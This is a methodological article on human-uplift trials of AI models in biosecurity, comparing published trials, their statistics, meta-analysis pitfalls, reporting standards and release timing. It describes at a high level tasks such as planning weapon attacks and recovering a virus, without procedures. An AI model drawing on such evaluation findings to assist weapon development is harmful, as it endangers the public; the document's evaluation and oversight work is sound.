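5. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for the remaining error. Accept the simulator if the whole interval is within the acceptable range, reject it if the whole interval is outside, and otherwise collect more human data.

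The last step, Zerhoudi's decision rule, requires a lot of human data. In the server study, a trial with 150 people estimates the gain with a standard error of 3.9 points. To show that a simulated gain is within 5 points of the truth, the team would need about 360 people, even if the simulated and human estimates matched exactly. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers with that much human data would be just as happy using it alone.

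The gain in precision can also be small. In one application, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones improved precision by at most as much as 1,275 extra human decisions would have. The correction assumes that the human sample represents the target population and that nobody trained the simulator on that sample.

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a similar series of checks but excludes safety-critical claims that lack independent human validation. That would rule out relying on a simulator alone in most biosecurity and cyber uplift studies.

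### When the calibration expires

Calibrating a simulator is most worthwhile when a team can reuse it many times, but each reuse may involve a change that makes the correction wrong.

| What changes | Why the old correction may fail |
|---|---|
| The simulator's model or prompts | Changing the model moved the agent's average score from 0.64 to 0.80 in Jain and Sandhu's test |
| The AI under test | In *ChatBench*, leaving people out caused a much larger error for GPT-4o than for Llama |
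| The tasks | In Zerhoudi's survey data, corrections borrowed from unrelated questions raised the average error from 19 points to 25 |
| The people | Seshadri and colleagues found a calibration error of 12 points for one group of US participants and 20 for another |

A team should recalibrate after any of these changes unless it has human data showing that the correction still holds. Zerhoudi found that a correction can carry over to new people when the questions stay the same. Corrections estimated in seven countries reduced the average error in five others from 19 points to 13, though 13 points is still a large error.

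The effects of small changes to a prompt are harder to judge. Seshadri and colleagues added an instruction to limit politeness, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. But with only five runs per task, about that many would be expected to move if the same prompt were run again. More runs of both versions would show whether the instruction mattered.

A calibration can also become outdated when the team changes nothing, because real users keep learning. Regular checks with new participants would reveal this, but small checks reveal only large errors. With 20 people attempting five servers each, a team could reliably detect only shifts of about 15 points or more in the average score, and 15 points is more than the AI's entire benefit in the server study.

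## Whether the published trials agree and what their reports leave out

Simulated users can't replace people in the arm without AI, so evidence about misuse still comes from trials with human participants. About a dozen such trials in biosecurity are public. They used different tasks, scoring rules and comparison groups, so it's hard to tell whether their results conflict.

RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic ran the oldest trials, which Gupta and colleagues summarise in the paper on their own July 2026 study. Anthropic has since described newer trials in its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. The table uses two of these, the cards for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026). A dash means the summary or card doesn't give that detail.

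| Trial | People | Task | Comparison | Time allowed | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 small teams | Attack planning on paper | Internet only | – | Mid-2023 | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written biological-threat tasks | Internet only | – | GPT-4 | At most a mild benefit, not significant after correction |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Mixed threat tasks | Three arms | – | Claude 3 | No significant benefit |
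| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory work | – | – | A Claude model | No evidence of a benefit |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 per arm | Planning on paper | No AI | – | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Scores 2.53 and 1.70 times the control group's |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | One laboratory procedure | Internet only | 3 days per attempt | ChatGPT o1 | First attempt: 3 of 5 succeeded with AI, 1 of 5 without |
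| Active Site | 153 novices | Five laboratory tasks | Internet only | 8 weeks | Mid-2025 | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices | Written biology problems | Internet only | Up to 13 hours per task | 2025 | Odds of a correct answer about 4 times as high |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 28 PhD-level biologists | Writing a laboratory protocol | Internet only | 16 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Better protocols with Mythos Preview |
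| Anthropic, June 2026 | 10 PhD chemists | Planning on paper | Internet only | – | Claude Mythos 5 | "Significant uplift", no figures |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with little training | Attack planning on paper, four weapon types | Search engine | 6 hours | Unnamed, pre-release | Material benefit for one type |

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) has more than 200 pages, and about two of them cover chemical and biological evaluations with human participants. The company concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

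The trials in the table that tested models from 2023 and early 2024 found no significant benefit from AI, while most of the later written trials found one. Better models are probably part of the reason, but the kind of task matters too. Active Site and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* both tested novices with models from 2025, and only the written tasks showed a large benefit.

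The written trials don't all agree either. Biologists wrote better protocols with Mythos Preview, but Gupta and colleagues found no material benefit for biological plans. Their participants had far less training, their model may have been weaker, and their standard was strict. They counted a benefit as material only if it was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, was at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise an existing plan. In at least one of the four areas, these two comparisons gave significant results in opposite directions.

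Even with 527 participants, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. For biological plans written from scratch, it compared 49 people who had the model with 90 who didn't. Groups of this size give 80% power to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, or about 0.7 standard deviations if the correction for multiple comparisons covers 20 measures.

### Does any trial replicate another?

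No two trials in the table tested the same question on different people. RAND's and OpenAI's 2024 trials both found no significant benefit, but this is weak evidence that the true effects were similar. If RAND's 15 teams were split about evenly, its trial had 80% power only for differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a benefit that OpenAI's larger trial would have detected.

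The trials at Los Alamos and Active Site are more alike, because both had novices do real laboratory work with or without AI. But participants at Los Alamos attempted a single procedure, and an expert helped them when they got stuck. Active Site's participants had no such help. Success was 3 times as likely with AI as without it at Los Alamos, but only 0.79 times as likely on Active Site's core tasks. On the logarithmic scale used to compare ratios, these results differ by only about 1.2 standard errors, so chance could explain the gap, as could the differences in design.

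The Los Alamos result also depends on which outcome is compared. The AI group led by 3 to 1 on first attempts, by 4 to 3 after second attempts, and by 3 to 2 among people whose samples contained the right protein. Romero-Severson and colleagues published every participant's result for each day, so readers can work out these counts. The text mistakenly gives the internet group one additional success on the second attempt, while the table shows two.

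Anthropic's protocol trials come closest to a repeated experiment. PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise wrote instructions for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked the instructions for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

| Group | People | Days to complete the 16 hours | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
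| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |

The Opus 4.6 group did worse than the group using the older Opus model, but it had one day less, and Anthropic acknowledges that trial conditions may explain some of the differences. Chance may explain the rest. If individual results had a standard deviation of 2 failures, the difference of 1.0 failures between the two Opus groups would be only about 1.1 standard errors. The Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview groups both had three days, and the improvement of 2.3 failures with Mythos Preview would be about 2.7 standard errors.

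These comparisons involve different models, so they aren't replications. Two internet-only groups in the series, of 11 and 6 people, come closer to a replication because Anthropic ran them on the same task. Comparing their averages would show how much results shift when the people and conditions change but the model doesn't. The card's account of the trial leaves out how the company assigned people to groups, which readers would need to know before attributing the differences to the models.

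A small trial can still be enough to answer a narrow question. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 failures would be notable. With 12 people and a standard deviation of 2, the 95% confidence interval for the Mythos Preview group's average would run from about 3.0 to 5.6, well above that threshold.

The June trials support weaker conclusions. In one exercise, three specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists each worked with an expert in language models on a defensive problem in plant biology. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If all six teams were equally good, two generalist teams would still finish on top by chance one time in five. Every team also had the model, so the exercise can't show how the generalists would have done without it.

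### What a pooled average would hide

Researchers can average trials in a meta-analysis in two main ways. A fixed-effect average is based on the assumption that every trial estimates the same true effect, and it weights trials by their precision alone. A random-effects average allows the true effect to differ between trials, and the standard deviation of those true effects is called τ (tau).

Suppose five teams each run their own version of the server study. Each estimate has a standard error of 4 points, and the teams find gains of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 points. The average is 10, and the variance of the five estimates is 40. Chance accounts for 4² = 16 of this, which leaves 24 for τ², so the true gain seems to vary between trials with a standard deviation of about 5 points.

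In a random-effects average, each trial gets this weight:

> weight = 1/(SE² + τ²)

The five trials are equally precise, so they count equally here. When trials differ in precision, τ² makes their weights more even than they would be in a fixed-effect average. With a τ of 5, a trial with a standard error of 1 gets about 2.3 times the weight of one with a standard error of 6, instead of 36 times.

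The standard error of the average is √(40/5), or 2.8 points. To estimate the true gain in a new trial of the same kind, analysts calculate a prediction interval, which also includes the variation between trials:

> prediction interval = average ± *t* × √(τ² + SE(average)²)

With only five trials, *t* is about 2.8 instead of the usual 2, because the estimate of τ is rough.

| Method | 95% interval, in points | What it describes |
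|---|---|---|
| Fixed-effect average | 6.5 to 13.5 | The one true gain, if all trials share it |
| Random-effects average | 2.1 to 17.9 | The average true gain across trials like these |
| Prediction interval | −5.7 to 25.7 | The true gain in a new trial like these |

The AI helps on average, but it could still do harm in the next team's version of the trial. A loss of 2 points in a sixth team's trial would not contradict the first five results.

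The same calculation would give a meaningless result for the biosecurity trials. On Active Site's core laboratory tasks, the odds of success with AI were 0.78 times the odds without it. For the written problems in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the ratio was about 4.16. A random-effects average of the two is about 2, so a reviewer could report that AI doubles novices' odds of success in biology, even though that describes neither the laboratory work nor the written problems.

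Other trials can't be included in the calculation without more data. Some teams counted critical failures, others had experts grade plans, and some published only a p-value or a ratio. Converting every result to standard deviations would put them on one scale, but a standard deviation in exam answers would still measure something different from one in laboratory progress. Model dates also vary with the types of task and participant, and eleven trials are too few to separate their effects. The published trials may also be unrepresentative, since some teams never expect to publish theirs.

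Pooling results would make sense if several teams gave similar people the same task and models and measured the same outcome. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends preparing for this by reporting means, standard deviations, group sizes and exact p-values, and by sharing data on individual participants where possible. With individual data, an analyst could score everyone on a common set of steps instead of combining incompatible summaries.

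### How shared transcripts changed an explanation

Sharing data can also change how researchers interpret a single trial. In Active Site's DNA task, only 12 of the 77 people with AI succeeded. According to the original coding, 60 requested materials and 56 of those requested the right ones, so it looked as though the models had got most people past planning and inexperience with lab work had then stopped them.

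Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, checked this in November 2026 using the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They found that many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, of which the right ones were only a subset. So they recoded this step by what each person had actually used in their final attempt:

| People with AI who | Original coding | Recoded |
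|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a method that could work | – | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

The apparent success rate at the bench rises from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). The models often gave wrong advice on choosing the pieces and method, although this required no laboratory skill and a model with enough information should have been able to help.

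The distinction matters for forecasts because a better chatbot might not help much if the main obstacle was poor manual skill, but newer models could remove the obstacle if it was wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes, and that the 2025 models performed much worse than the newer ones when prompts were poor.

The 41% success rate probably overestimates how well everyone would have done with good advice, because people who identified the right pieces despite bad advice may also have been more careful at the bench. At that rate, about 25 of the 60 people who requested materials would have finished, instead of 12. Better answers from newer models don't show that novices would succeed with them either, so testing that would take another trial.

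The recoding changed the explanation for the trial's main result but not the result itself, since the same 12 people succeeded. Nobody could have checked the explanation from the success rates alone, and many trials don't keep the records that the recoding depended on. If the participants had written down only whether each attempt worked, nobody would have noticed the extra requests.

In the SCORE results from the social sciences, 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% came close to the original figure. In new data, the typical effect was less than half its original size. If uplift studies are similar, a team repeating one would need more than four times as many people to detect the effect.

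*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also cites findings from this research that about a quarter of articles in fields that require data and code sharing contained non-trivial coding errors, and that results were more reproducible in journals that require data sharing. Stricter journals may attract more careful authors, but outsiders still need the data and code to find such errors.

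### Which reporting standard fits

Several checklists cover part of what an uplift report needs.

| Standard | Written for | Particularly useful for | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Reports of clinical trials of AI | Software versions, updates, and how people used the AI | Assumes a medical setting |
| SPIRIT-AI (2020) | Plans for those trials | The intended use, interface and handling of updates, all fixed in advance | Assumes a medical setting |
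| STREAM (2025) | Developers' reports on chemical and biological benchmarks | The exact model and safeguards, and what result would change the conclusion | Gives only preliminary guidance on uplift studies |
| The 33 guidelines (2026) | Randomised trials of people with AI | Experience with AI, contamination, shared advice and data for pooling | Nobody has yet tested whether they improve studies |

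The 33 guidelines fit an uplift study best, and they also recommend publishing a completed CONSORT-AI or SPIRIT-AI checklist. A company also needs to explain how a trial affected its decision to release a model, and STREAM covers that better. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report how long they had to interpret the results before release and whether anyone seriously disagreed about the interpretation. Clinical trial reports don't normally include either detail, but both help a reader judge a rushed decision.

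Gupta and colleagues' report is long but leaves simple questions open. They give a total of 527 usable participants, while the group sizes in their table add up to 531. They call the study a randomised trial, but describe the assignment only as an attempt to balance the groups' experience with language models. Under the CONSORT guidelines, a trial report should include a diagram showing how many people entered, left and were analysed in each group, which would probably explain the four extra people. It should also state who carried out the randomisation and how.

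Missing details also make it harder for later researchers to compare trials by model. RAND didn't name the models in its 2024 trial, and Gupta and colleagues describe those models as anonymised in one place and as GPT-4 in another.

A completed checklist shows what a team claims to have done, but not whether it did it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore proposes four levels of transparency:

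1. **Disclosure.** The team reports whether it followed each practice, such as registering its plan, and how.
2. **Sharing.** It puts the plan, data, code and other materials where others can use them.
3. **Verification.** An independent party confirms that these are complete and that the code produces the reported results.
4. **Repeatability.** Other researchers test whether the result is reproducible, robust and replicable.

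The Los Alamos team shared a table of individual results, which was enough to reveal the slip in the text. Anthropic's June card gives group sizes for the chemists but no scores, so it falls short even of full disclosure. With seven people in one group and three in the other, the 95% interval for the difference between them would extend about 1.6 standard deviations either side of the estimate. The model may well have helped, but readers can't tell how much.

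The fourth level differs in kind from the others, because a team can disclose, share and verify everything about a trial and the result can still fail to replicate. Transparency makes errors easier to find, but it doesn't make the original estimate more precise.

### What secrecy justifies leaving out

Biosecurity teams have good reasons not to publish everything, since a successful attack plan or a list of the mistakes that made participants fail could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving such details out of the public report and giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which then provides a statement for the report.

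This conflicts somewhat with the four levels, which put public sharing before verification. For a dangerous task, going straight to confidential verification would be better. An institute could rerun the analysis and regrade a sample of plans without publishing either. Readers would still have to trust the institute, so it should state which files it saw and which calculations it repeated, not just that the trial was sound.

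Security concerns don't justify withholding how many people were in each arm, how they were assigned, how long they had or how widely their scores varied. These details don't help an attacker, and without them nobody can tell whether two trials disagree.

Commercial secrecy is harder to defend. Gupta and colleagues, several of whom worked at Amazon, sensibly blinded participants by calling the model "FarSite". But their paper doesn't identify the model either, so other researchers can't test it on a benchmark or repeat the study with it. A developer that wants to protect an unreleased product could at least tell an independent evaluator which model it was and name it publicly after release.

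After finding a material benefit, the developer changed the model's training and its content filter. Gupta and colleagues report that follow-up tests found no threshold exceeded, but they don't say how many people took part or what they scored. Some of the drop may be due to chance, as it often is after an unusually high result. The changes may well have worked, but to show this, the team could have retested the old version alongside the new one, with participants randomly assigned to one or the other.

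McCaslin and colleagues also point to industries in which companies presented safety evidence selectively. The drug company Merck, for example, obscured worrying data about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Such cases are a reason not to leave verification to the company selling the product, though they don't mean that AI developers are doing the same.

### Trials that take longer than a release

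Even a developer willing to share everything may not have time for a long trial. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, according to an account by a co-author of Active Site's trial, published by METR. A team of four spent more than a year on that trial, and four new leading models came out while participants were in the laboratory.

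Anthropic's protocol trial, at 16 hours per person, fits a release schedule much better than Active Site's trial, in which participants could attend up to 156 hours of sessions. The shorter trial can show whether people write a better plan, but not whether they can carry it out. Anthropic stresses that there would still be a large gap between writing even a perfect protocol and executing it.

The wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. That is much more than it costs to run a benchmark, but building one is expensive too. The METR account estimates that a well-known virology test cost $0.4 million to build and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Developers can reuse a benchmark for each new model, but it can no longer rule out much risk once models outscore experts. According to the account, a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation, is a bigger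 obstacle than money.

Romero-Severson and colleagues agree that nobody can run a laboratory trial for every release. They suggest running a few large trials, perhaps through a consortium, to find exactly where AI helps people, then building benchmarks around those points. The METR author proposes a large trial about every six months to check whether benchmark scores still predict what people can do. The two proposals complement each other well, since a benchmark based on the step where novices failed in 2025 could be tested against novices again in 2026 to see whether a higher score had led to more completed work.

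A regular series would also lower the cost of each trial, because the laboratory, tasks and assessors would already be in place. According to the METR account, adding another model would be straightforward once participants had been recruited. That is true if everyone in the AI arm can choose between models, as they could in Active Site's trial. Estimating each model's effect would take more people. With 75 people per arm, a trial comparing two models with the internet alone needs 225 participants, compared with 150 for one model.

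Shared funding would reduce the cost to any one company, and a fixed schedule would make it harder to choose a convenient time or drop an awkward result. Each trial could repeat one task from the last, scored the same way, and include a new internet-only arm. Researchers could then separate changes in the models from changes in the people, which they can't do with the trials published so far. The scheme would still be too slow to inform the release of a particular model, so the developer would have to act on benchmarks and short trials.

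The METR author acknowledges that this is acceptable only if the developer can tighten safeguards afterwards and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter when a trial finds a problem. If it has published the model's files, people can keep using copies they have already downloaded, so the trial would need to come before the release.
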